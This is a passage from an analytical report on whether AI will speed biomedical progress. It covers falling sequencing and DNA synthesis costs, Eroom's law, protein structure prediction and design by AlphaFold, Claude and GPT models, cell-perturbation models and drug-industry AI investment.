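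A medically useful result costs more than sequencing alone. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing, but leaves out assembling the sequence, finding its variants and interpreting them. Human Longevity (2026) charges consumers $599 for a clinical-grade genome, ten times Ultima's figure. Illumina (2026) offers laboratories a $395 version that covers stretches of DNA that standard methods read badly. Assembly, variant-finding and interpretation have not fallen in cost as fast as the chemistry, so they make up a growing share of the total.

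### Writing DNA

*DNA Synthesis Cost Data* (Carlson, 2022) lists synthesis prices that Carlson began collecting in 2000, mostly by phoning people and asking. The price of a synthetic gene fell 200-fold, from $4 a letter in 2003 to $0.02 in 2017. The price of the short strands from which suppliers traditionally assembled genes fell only threefold, from $0.15 to $0.05 a letter.

A finished gene could become cheaper than those strands because suppliers learned to make strands in tiny volumes on chips. Carlson (2025), in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, could not establish what the chip-made strands cost. Suppliers' claims ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 cents per letter.

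McCarty puts the price of synthetic DNA at about $0.10 a letter, with no fall since 2020. That is five times Carlson's figure for 2017, though the two figures may be for different products. Carlson also warns that suppliers' prices vary widely and that some have sold below cost, so a rise might only mean that a supplier could no longer afford its losses.

Carlson argues that the market is weak because a company that has found the right gene needs to buy it only once, and cells then copy it as often as the company likes. Better computer chips, by contrast, need more transistors, so every improvement in electronics has increased the demand for transistors. Demand for synthetic DNA did grow, but prices fell about as fast, so the industry's total revenue barely changed in a decade and many suppliers went bankrupt.

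Kurzweil, who proposed the law of accelerating returns, helped make Carlson's curves famous, but Carlson sees "no technological determinism here". Moore's law continued because chipmakers planned for it and customers paid for it. A biological technology without paying customers can stall even when engineers know how to improve it.

### Biological data

Cheap sequencing greatly increased the amount of data. From about 2014, the amount of DNA sequence added to GenBank, a public archive, doubled roughly every 18 months, according to Markov Bio. Scientists also learned to use sequencing machines to measure which genes are active in individual cells. The number of cells in a typical study grew tenfold in a little under three years. One method was used on 50,000 worm cells in 2017 and on four million human cells in 2020.

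Protein structures have accumulated much more slowly. The Protein Data Bank, the public collection used to train AlphaFold, passed 100,000 entries in 2014 and 200,000 in early 2023. Scientists usually have to purify each protein and examine it with X-rays or an electron microscope, and cheap sequencing does little to speed that up. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, but these are not new measurements.

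| Input | Period | Change | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a genome | 2001 to 2022 | Fell 180,000-fold | Halved every 14 months |
| Price of a genome, by Illumina's figures | 2015 to 2025 | Fell 5-fold | Halved every 4.3 years |
| Price of a synthetic gene | 2003 to 2017 | Fell 200-fold | Halved every 22 months |
| Price of short DNA strands | 2003 to 2017 | Fell 3-fold | Halved every 9 years |
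| Cells per single-cell study | To about 2022 | Grew 10-fold in 3 years | Doubled every 11 months |
| Measured protein structures | 2014 to 2023 | Doubled | Doubled every 9 years |

The growth in single-cell data most resembles AI's growth curves, but it is measured in cells rather than people. Researchers can learn a great deal about cells from four million of them taken from a few dozen donors, but little about how patients differ. The tissue often comes from people who have died, so it cannot show how they would have responded to a drug.

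### Eroom's law

The most important output, new medicines, followed a very different path. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. Over 60 years the decline compounds to

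*2^(60/9) ≈ 102*

This matches the OECD's report of a hundredfold fall between 1950 and 2010. OpenAI cites an 80-fold fall, which would mean halving every nine and a half years, so the two figures reflect the same trend.

Regulators kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year for decades, while companies spent more and more on each one. Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes for the rising cost per drug.

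"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) calls one cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. Drug companies are in a position much like that of songwriters who had to beat the Beatles with every new song while the old records were nearly free. Old drugs work as well as ever after their patents expire, and generic versions often settle at about a tenth of the original price. Generics rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. A new drug has to improve on them, and small improvements take large trials to detect. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between treatments, so proving a benefit half as large takes about four times as many people.

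Another cause is the "cautious regulator". In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States began requiring proof that drugs worked and stronger evidence that they were safe. Regulators seldom relax such rules.

The paper also blamed a tendency to "throw money at it". Companies hired more staff and started more projects because they believed more spending would produce more drugs, or at least get them to market before a rival.

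Finally, they described a "basic research–brute force" bias. Companies came to believe that using molecular biology and screening huge numbers of compounds would find better drugs than the older practice of testing fewer compounds in whole animals and people. The search for antibiotics went wrong in this way.

These explanations are hard to separate, but some fit the data better than others. Productivity fell steadily for six decades. Regulation tightened in steps, while the stock of cheap generics grew steadily, so the growth of generics matches the decline better. The OECD also argues that generics pushed companies towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory tests are poor predictors of how drugs will perform in patients. Scientists do not seem to have run out of possible targets or molecules.

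AI would affect some of these causes more than others. It won't make old drugs less effective, and regulators would have to decide to ask for less evidence. Its effect on the brute-force bias would depend on whether it improved the tests or only increased the number of candidates tested.

Eroom's law is a crude measure. It counts a drug that cures hepatitis C the same as one that slightly improves on an existing pill. An approval in 2010 also required much more evidence than one in 1950, so some of the extra money paid for better knowledge of whether drugs work. But other measures declined as well. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, and research spending has since overtaken profits.

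### A partial recovery

The number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and has since risen modestly, while annual approvals have roughly doubled. The OECD attributes part of the recovery to genetics, which helped companies find patients whose illness has a single known cause. Many of those illnesses are rare, so the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. The number of people who might benefit per dollar has therefore risen less than the number of drugs, and may not have risen at all.

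Analysts disagree about whether the recovery will last. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, found that efficiency had stabilised but that too many drugs still failed late in development. It estimated the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion and expressed doubt that a sustained turnaround had begun.

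The consulting firm Deloitte uses analysts' sales forecasts to track the return that 20 large companies can expect on their research spending. Its 2026 report, *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, puts the average return at 7.0% in 2025, up from 5.9% in 2024 and a low of 1.2% in 2022. But 38% of the expected income comes from one family of drugs for obesity and diabetes. Without those drugs, the return was 2.9%, down from 3.8% in 2024 and less than investors could have earned on US government bonds.

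Deloitte's estimate of the cost of developing a drug, including the cost of failures, rose by a fifth in one year to $2.67 billion. This is well below the review's $3.5 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on which companies they cover and how they spread the cost of failed drugs over successful ones, so the direction of change is more informative than the amount.

The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* reports that companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025. Thirty of them work in a way no earlier drug did, and thirty were available only in China. Companies launched 388 over five years, and the institute expects 350 to 400 over the next five. It bases that forecast on past success rates and the drugs already in late trials, so the forecast doesn't account for surprises, but it does mean that the number of drugs close to reaching patients has not grown.

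Development has also become slower. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports that the median time in clinical development reached 10 years in 2025, after 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). OpenAI's figure of 8.3 years probably covers a different set of drugs. Roland's *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026) adds that this matches the longest time of the past decade and that success rates across the industry had not changed. Trials took longer, partly because recruiting patients took longer, and the gaps between trials grew by three months. IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and sells services meant to speed them up, so it has a reason to emphasize delays.

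These figures can't show what today's AI will do, because a drug that finished ten years of development in 2025 entered human trials around 2015, before AlphaFold existed. But companies had several years in which AI could have shortened recruitment or the gaps between trials, and both got longer. Deloitte says the savings expected from AI have "not yet been realised at scale". It blames companies for running small pilot projects instead of reorganising their research, though it also sells advice on such reorganisations.

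### Life expectancy

People care more about how long and how well they live than about the number of drugs. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from about 67 years in 2000 to about 73 in 2024. Much of the gain came from getting known remedies, such as childhood vaccines and HIV drugs, to more people in poorer countries. American life expectancy was no higher in 2022 than in 2002, and by 2024 it had recovered only to its 2014 level of about 79.

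In October 2024, two publications drew opposite conclusions from the record of life expectancy. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues examined eight of the longest-lived countries, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. They found that, overall, life expectancy was rising more slowly than before, and thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100. In the same week, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* pointed out that life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century, and argued that doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend".

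Amodei's comparison is misleading because the first doubling of life expectancy came largely from preventing deaths in childhood. Saving a baby can add 75 years of life, while curing an 80-year-old's cancer may add only a few years before something else kills them. For the same reason, ending all cancer would raise American life expectancy by only about three years, and raising it to 150 would require slowing ageing.

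But the slowdown doesn't prove that radical life extension is impossible. Olshansky and his colleagues extrapolated from medicine that treats one disease at a time, and they acknowledged that slowing biological ageing would change their conclusion. The two sides disagree mostly about whether science will find a way to slow ageing, which can't be predicted from past death rates.

### Breakthroughs made largely without AI

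The past decade had several large successes that average figures can obscure. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were probably the fastest. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines in December. Cheap sequencing clearly helped, because scientists could read and share the genome of an unknown virus within weeks of the first reported cases.

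The other ingredients took much longer. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it did not set off a harmful immune reaction. Other researchers spent years developing the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and learned from a related coronavirus how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. AI's role was small. Software helped adjust the genetic sequence, and Pfizer used machine learning to help check its trial data. The vaccines arrived quickly because of that earlier research, because governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and because the virus was so widespread that the trials soon recorded enough infections.

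Gene editing has gone from a laboratory method to a treatment designed for one person. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated KJ Muldoon, the infant whose personalised therapy OpenAI cites. A rare mutation prevented his liver from clearing ammonia from his blood. To correct it, the doctors used a form of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA. He could then eat more protein and needed less medicine, but doctors could not say that he was cured. One patient, without a comparison group, is also weak evidence of how others would respond. Sequencing was again essential because it identified the mutation. AI played at most a supporting role, because scientists had already developed the editor and its delivery system, and the team chose among versions by testing them in cells and animals.

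The drugs behind Deloitte's figures are the clearest case of a large benefit to many people. They imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. Scientists discovered it in the early 1980s while studying the gene for another hormone, when reading a single gene was slow, skilled work. Natural GLP-1 breaks down within minutes, so chemists at Novo Nordisk spent years modifying it, with no significant help from AI, until one version, semaglutide, lasted about a week. The FDA approved semaglutide for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021, after a trial in which people lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks. It later reduced heart attacks and strokes as well.

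The IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications* page lists GLP-1 drugs and COVID-19 medicines as major influences on the growth of American drug spending since 2020, which confirms that these products are widely used.

These cases suggest that medicine was still advancing before AI arrived. Biomedicine would probably produce more advances of this size over the next decade even if AI stopped improving today, so a forecaster can credit AI only with progress beyond that baseline.

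### From cheap inputs to faster medicine

Many forecasts of convergence assume that output will speed up when an important input becomes cheap. Sequencing is the best test of that assumption so far, because few important inputs have become so much cheaper. As its cost fell 180,000-fold, the number of new drugs per year roughly doubled, the cost per drug rose, and trials got longer.

Cheap sequencing can't explain the start of the recovery around 2010. Although the cost of sequencing collapsed just beforehand, most of the drugs approved in 2010 had entered human trials by the early 2000s, when a genome still cost tens of millions of dollars. Cheap sequencing can explain some later approvals, particularly for rare diseases and some cancers.

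A simple calculation suggests why the benefit was limited. Suppose a drug programme needs the genomes of 10,000 people. At the 2001 cost of $95 million each, sequencing them would have cost $950 billion, so nobody could have done it. At $500 each it costs $5 million, about 0.2% of Deloitte's $2.67 billion. The fall in cost made a new kind of research possible, but a further fall to zero would save almost nothing. It is still expensive to find out what the genes do and whether a drug that acts on them helps patients.

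The test is imperfect. Productivity might have kept falling after 2010 without cheap sequencing, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Discoveries made with cheap sequencing may also not have reached patients yet, since a target found in 2018 could easily take until the 2030s to lead to a drug.

The result also leaves open what AI will do. It counts heavily against Kurzweil's forecast for medicine, but less against Amodei's, which relies on AI doing the scientists' work. If interpretation has been scarce since 2008, cheap reasoning could put the cheap data to use. But if evidence from patients is scarce, cheaper reasoning may help as little as cheaper sequencing has, and trials will take up an even larger share of the time and money.

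## Whether progress in AI carries over to predicting and designing biology

Sequencing machines have given biologists more data than they can interpret, and AI may be able to interpret it for them. AI can now predict the shapes of most single proteins and design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, but it is still poor at predicting how a living cell will respond to a change.

### The shapes of proteins

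Measuring the structure of one protein can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in a 2020 contest, avoids much of that work by predicting structures from two kinds of evidence.

AlphaFold lines up the sequences of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. *Starting at Go* explains that this happens even when the two are far apart on the chain. AlphaFold uses these paired mutations as clues to which parts of the protein are close together.

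AlphaFold also draws on known structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program learned from the Protein Data Bank and can start from the measured structure of a closely related protein. The program keeps an estimate for every pair of amino acids and adjusts these estimates to make them geometrically consistent. For example, if A is near B and B is near C, then A and C can't be far apart. It then places the amino acids in space, feeds the result back in and repeats the process. To get more training data, the developers had an early version predict the structures of about 350,000 unmeasured proteins, then trained the final version on its most confident predictions as well as on real structures.

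The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest to predict protein structures, has run every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, so they cannot have seen the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant.

AlphaFold was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, while relatives beyond the first hundred or so added little accuracy. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence collections, accuracy fell by an average of 6 points out of 100, and by more than 20 for a few proteins. Cheap sequencing therefore contributed to a major scientific advance.

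Later versions of AlphaFold had less room to improve. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that at least one team in the 2024 contest correctly predicted the overall fold of each single-protein target, and that progress since 2022 was only subtle. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports average scores on 12 single proteins of 82.5 out of 100 for AlphaFold 2 and 83.8 for AlphaFold 3.

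Proteins usually work in groups, called complexes, whose shapes are harder to predict than those of single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of complexes for which at least one team made an acceptable prediction rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022, after DeepMind retrained AlphaFold on complexes. By a stricter standard, the leading teams in 2024 predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes accurately.

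It is especially difficult to predict how antibodies, which include many modern drugs, bind to their targets. An antibody and its target have not evolved together, so their sequences contain no paired changes to learn from. The most successful team in 2024 got more than 60% of these cases right. It relied mainly on an older method rather than AlphaFold, using a computer to try many ways of fitting the two shapes together. But there were only eight cases, too few to show that the older method is better.

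Extra computing power helps up to a point. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting complexes, but that the difference disappeared when researchers used AlphaFold 2 to generate a very large number of candidates. Researchers must then pick the right candidate, and even the team best at this recognised its own best prediction only about 60% of the time.

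The organisers of CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, wrote that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau" in some areas. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a Chinese team took several first places at the next contest, in November 2026, by running several prediction programs and choosing among their results. These rankings do not show how much accuracy improved.

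Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, may already have moved past the plateau. In February 2026, it announced a "drug design engine" that predicts how proteins and possible drugs fit together (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company says the engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of one benchmark, where the examples least resemble the training data, and made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often on 334 antibody cases. It also says the engine predicts binding strength more accurately than slow physics-based simulations do, without needing a measured structure.

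These are the company's own results, and none comes from a blind contest. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who is building an open version of AlphaFold at Columbia University, still called the engine "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't tell what produced the improvement. A scientist at the drug company Takeda noted that Isomorphic had tried to obtain other companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop a rival program, thinks public data could have been enough. If he is right, better AI can still get a good deal more out of the measurements biologists already have.

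### Designing proteins and genomes

To design a protein, researchers choose a function and look for a sequence that will perform it. They usually test whether the protein binds to a chosen target. Laboratories can make hundreds of designs and measure binding within weeks. The share that bind is called the hit rate.

RFdiffusion, a model from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, generates a protein's shape, and a second model proposes amino acids that should fold into it. GeekWeek's *Rekordowy wynik AI w chemii i biotechnologii. Ludzie zostali daleko w tyle* reports that Anthropic's Claude ran such tools itself, choosing where on each target the protein should bind, picking the design software and refining the sequences. Two outside companies tested the designs and found proteins that bound to 14 of the 15 targets.

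OpenAI had its GPT-6.2 model do more of the design itself. For the first set of proteins, GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the shapes, a biological model supplied the sequences, and other biological models helped choose which designs to make. In the later tests, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences. The table lists the counts from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) beside Claude's.

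| What the AI designed | Designs | Bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small proteins for 15 targets (Claude with specialised tools) | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |
| Small proteins for five targets (GPT-6.2 with specialised tools) | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for known binders of three targets (GPT-6.2) | 189 | 109 | 58% |
| New sequences for three unpublished shapes (GPT-6.2) | 107 | 14 | 13% |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies (GPT-6.2) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
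| New versions of parts of five antibody drugs (GPT-6.2) | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The highest rates are for redesigns of proteins that already bound their targets, a much easier task than designing a binder from scratch. Some targets are also easier than others. Of GPT-6.2's 35 successes in the second row, 18 were for one target and only 1 for another.

Hit rates from different projects are hard to compare. Claude's 27% is well above the 10 to 15% that GeekWeek gives as the usual rate in the industry, but it is within the range of BindCraft, a specialised design program published in 2025, which had achieved 10% to 100% depending on the target. OpenAI acknowledges that its own rates were lower than those in the original RFdiffusion study, and points out that the rate depends on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing them and on what they count as binding.

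An open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1 offers a fairer comparison. The 245 entrants had a hit rate of 3.7%, while Claude achieved 40%, and its best design bound about ten times as tightly as the winning entry. Claude had good tools and the entrants probably varied in skill, so the gap may be smaller against experts. Still, the result suggests that a language model can take over the specialist work of choosing and running design software.

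Enzymes are harder to design than proteins that only bind, because they also have to speed up a chemical reaction. According to a report relayed by SoylentNews, RFdiffusion2 solved all 41 problems in one set of enzyme design challenges, and the earlier version solved 16. One of its developers said that designed enzymes had always been at least ten times worse than natural ones, and that the new ones were "in the ballpark".

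Researchers have also built genome language models, which learn to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence instead of the next word of a text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. As a safety precaution, its developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. The AI-written viruses that infect bacteria came from models of this kind. Only a small share of the designs worked, but the researchers could test them quickly on harmless bacteria. Designing a whole cell is a much larger problem, because these viruses have about a dozen genes and a bacterium has thousands.

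A protein that binds its target still needs much more work before it can be a medicine. It may fail to block the target, break down in the blood or provoke the immune system.

### Predicting what a cell will do

Choosing the right target requires knowing what happens inside cells. A "virtual cell" would be a model that predicts how a cell responds when someone switches off a gene or adds a drug, including in experiments nobody has done. If it were accurate, researchers could try out thousands of targets on a computer.

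Several models attempt a limited version of this. They learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells and try to predict how that activity changes after a perturbation, meaning a deliberate change such as turning a gene up or down. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, a 2023 paper, reported that GEARS, one of the best-known of these models, predicted these changes better than the alternatives, including a method that assumed nothing would change.

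Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such models with better simple methods. They used an experiment in which scientists had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple method just added up the effects of the two genes:

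*activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity in untreated cells*

All seven models made larger errors than this sum, although they were trained on data from pairs and the sum used none. The sum is hard to beat because genes usually act independently. In the full dataset, the researchers found surprising combined effects in only about 4% of cases. Those cases are the reason to build a complicated model, but none of the seven was better at finding them than a method that always predicted no change. For most genes, three of the models gave nearly the same prediction whatever the perturbation.

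The models did no better with single genes they had never seen perturbed, where none consistently beat simply predicting the average of the training data. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on perturbations in a different type of cell. Training on large collections of unperturbed cells helped very little.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes mistakes in running the models less likely. But they used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, most of them cancerous. The developers of one model had excluded such cells from its training data.

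Critics also object to how researchers score the predictions. A method that always predicts the average can have a small error and still be useless for choosing a target, because it gives the same answer for every gene. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that some newer benchmarks use measures on which the large models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Error can also make the models look better than they are, because perturbed cells often change in similar ways whichever gene is involved, and a model can score well by learning only the shared change. *Systema* tries to correct for this, and in its tests on ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as established models.

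Other recent comparisons mostly agree. Wong, Hill and Moccia, who work for Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best deep learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025). *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports a similar result on four datasets for a different task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

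Better data may change this. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that can also predict the effects of chemicals, which none of the models it was tested against could do. Such a model would let researchers combine gene and drug experiments that they now analyse separately.

Patients are harder to predict than cells. Doctors record patients' conditions inconsistently, and nobody can give the same person a drug and a placebo at the same time.

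### Where AI works, and why

AI seems to do best where data are plentiful, laboratories record them in the same way, and answers are quick to check.

| Problem | Data | How researchers check a prediction | AI's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a single protein | More than 200,000 structures in one archive, and billions of sequences | Compare it with a measured structure | Nearly solved |
| How an antibody fits its target | Fewer structures, and no paired changes | Compare it with a measured structure | Improving, but the best reported results are private |
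| Designing a protein that binds | The same archive of proteins | Make it and test it within weeks | Works often enough to be useful |
| A cell's response to a new perturbation | Millions of cells, but few perturbations | Run the experiment within weeks | Simple methods still compete |
| A patient's response to a new drug | Small, private and inconsistent collections | Run a trial lasting years | Little independent evidence |

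The table fits this pattern only loosely. Checking a protein structure is slow, but AlphaFold's developers already had an archive of correct answers. Cell data are plentiful and fairly quick to check, yet the models still have limited success. The data have to include examples of what researchers want to predict, and most cell data describe undisturbed cells. Observing a million such cells may not show what happens when a gene stops working.

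Evolution produced such examples for proteins without researchers having to run experiments. Over millions of years, mutations changed proteins and natural selection removed many of the versions that did not work, so the surviving sequences resemble the results of an enormous experiment. There is no equivalent record of how human cells respond to drugs.

### Whether biological models improve with compute

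Language models have improved as companies spent more on computing, but AlphaFold suggests that progress in biological models does not depend so simply on that spending. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, which allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, well over 2,000 times as many. Biological models have grown since AlphaFold, but Evo 2's size and training data imply about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the GPT-4 estimate.

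More compute is less useful when data are short. Researchers often describe a language model's error with a formula of this kind:

*error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

Here *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of training data, *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. A larger model reduces only the middle term. One study of language models estimated *β* at about 0.28, which means that doubling the data reduces the last term by about 18%. If *β* were the same for protein structures, that reduction would take nine years, because their number took that long to double. In the same period, compute growing fivefold a year would increase about two-million-fold.

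The evidence is mixed on whether scaling up improves protein language models, which learn from sequences alone. *RITA* (2022) found that larger models were better at predicting how mutations affect a protein. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues that such models are still undertrained and would improve substantially if developers made them larger. But *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) found that training reached a plateau regardless of model or dataset size. Extra training mainly helped with proteins similar to those the model had already seen.

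These findings may be compatible because they measure different things. A model can keep getting better at guessing hidden amino acids without becoming more useful to a biologist. Models of ordinary language can likewise get better at predicting text without getting better at a given task. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis of 46 language tasks in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39%. In the 2024 structure contest, teams that used protein language models did no better than teams that didn't.

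Ideas from AI have carried over to biology more clearly than compute has. AlphaFold uses attention, a method for working out which parts of the input are relevant to each other, which had already transformed language models. But DeepMind's scientists had to adapt it to the geometry of proteins, and it is hard to predict when new ideas of that kind will come.

### Whether general models can get round the data shortage

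Progress in language models could also carry over to biology directly. A model trained on most of the biology and chemistry literature might work out answers that a specialised model would need more measurements to learn. Google appears to be favouring its general models. By July 2026 it had broken up the AlphaFold team and moved some of its members to its general model, Gemini, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. Others went to Isomorphic, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. But Google may have broken up the team for commercial reasons.

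OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* provides more direct evidence. The company gave its models basic coding tools but no specialised biology software, and says the latest ones matched or beat specialised models on most of its computer tests. On one design benchmark, an unreleased model met the criteria 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. Users can also change a GPT-6 model's task by rewriting the instructions, whereas a specialised model may need new software or more training.

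Predicting a whole protein structure remains a clear weakness. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Structure score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's unreleased research model | 0.38 |
| ESMFold2, a specialised model | 0.93 |

Two unrelated proteins typically score about 0.17, and a score above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right. The predictions of OpenAI's models have therefore improved from chance level to partly right, though they still get most folds wrong. This steady rise is some of the best evidence for dependence at this level, because successive general models did better on the same biological task. But OpenAI has not disclosed what biological data it used in training, so the later models may have improved because they were trained on more of it.

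In a test by a researcher at the biotechnology company Phylo, Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein language models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Sceptics suspect that some of language models' apparent skill also comes from reproducing their training data. OpenAI replies that some of its tests used unpublished structures. Of the 123 redesigned small proteins that bound, 38 shared only 30 to 50% of their sequence with the original, so the model had not merely copied the originals.

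A December 2026 test, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), shows how much general models still rely on stored data. It had 12 coding agents predict structures from the 2024 contest without specialised AI. The best agent averaged 56.9 points out of 100 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, but only 24.1 when it couldn't. Even with the databases, agents scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with no similar known structure. They also had trouble judging their own work, because the physics-based software they used to choose between two attempts did barely better than chance. Zheng concludes that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents. That may be true, but the agents did well mainly by finding and using existing measurements.

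These tests all involved proteins, for which data are unusually good. Predicting how cells behave would be a harder test of whether general intelligence can make up for missing measurements, and would give results much sooner than drug trials. Laboratories could perturb genes in human cell types that no dataset covers and keep the results secret until AI developers had submitted their predictions. The organisers would compare the accuracy of the predictions with that of simple averages and sums, and give extra weight to pairs of genes whose combined effect was surprising.

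Successive general models would show that progress in AI carries over to cell biology if, trained on the same cell data, each predicted these experiments better than the last and the later ones clearly beat the simple methods. Testing this would require developers to disclose what biological data each model was trained on, which OpenAI has not done for GPT-6.

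## How widely AI is used in biomedical research, and whether it speeds the work

Most large drug companies now use AI in their research, and several say it has halved the time early steps take. None has published a comparison showing how much of that saving came from AI. The main randomised trial of AI in laboratory work found no clear benefit, though it tested beginners and used models from 2025.

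### Use and investment

In November 2026, GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Novartis, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk, AstraZeneca and Sanofi told Reuters that they use AI to design molecules, choose among them and spot safety risks, according to CNA. An AstraZeneca executive said the company used it at every stage of discovery and development. Research institutes have adopted it too. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes laboratories that use AI agents to analyse and label data and to coordinate projects, tasks that can prolong research for years.

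The share of life-science papers that use AI is harder to estimate, because it depends on what counts as use. Kobak and colleagues estimated from changes in vocabulary that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. But scientists who used a model to polish an abstract may not have used AI in the research itself. Other uses go uncounted because nobody called them AI. Schrödinger, a company that combines physics simulations with machine learning, helped design a psoriasis pill that the FDA is now reviewing. Its chief executive, Ramy Farid, said "you didn't hear about it, because we weren't calling it AI", according to the Hindustan Times.

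Investors put $1.8 billion into drug companies that focus on AI in 2023 and $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Silicon Valley Bank figures in Fortune's *Investors plunking billions of dollars into AI focused biopharma companies* (2025). McKinsey, a consulting firm, put 2025 investment in AI drug discovery at $8.4 billion. For 2026, UA.News' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion for AI drug development* gives $23.2 billion, a figure from the data company Dealroom that may include start-ups that do not specialise in AI. Silicon Valley Bank, McKinsey and Dealroom probably define the sector differently, so their figures can't be combined to calculate a growth rate.

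Isomorphic Labs accounts for a large part of the 2026 total. It raised $5 billion in November, the most any private biotechnology company has raised in one round, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*. It has raised at least $7.7 billion in total but has not disclosed any drug in human trials. Hassabis said in January that the first trials would begin by the end of 2026. In November he declined to give a new date, but said that the company's regulatory submissions were on track and that it would have more to announce in 2027, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*.

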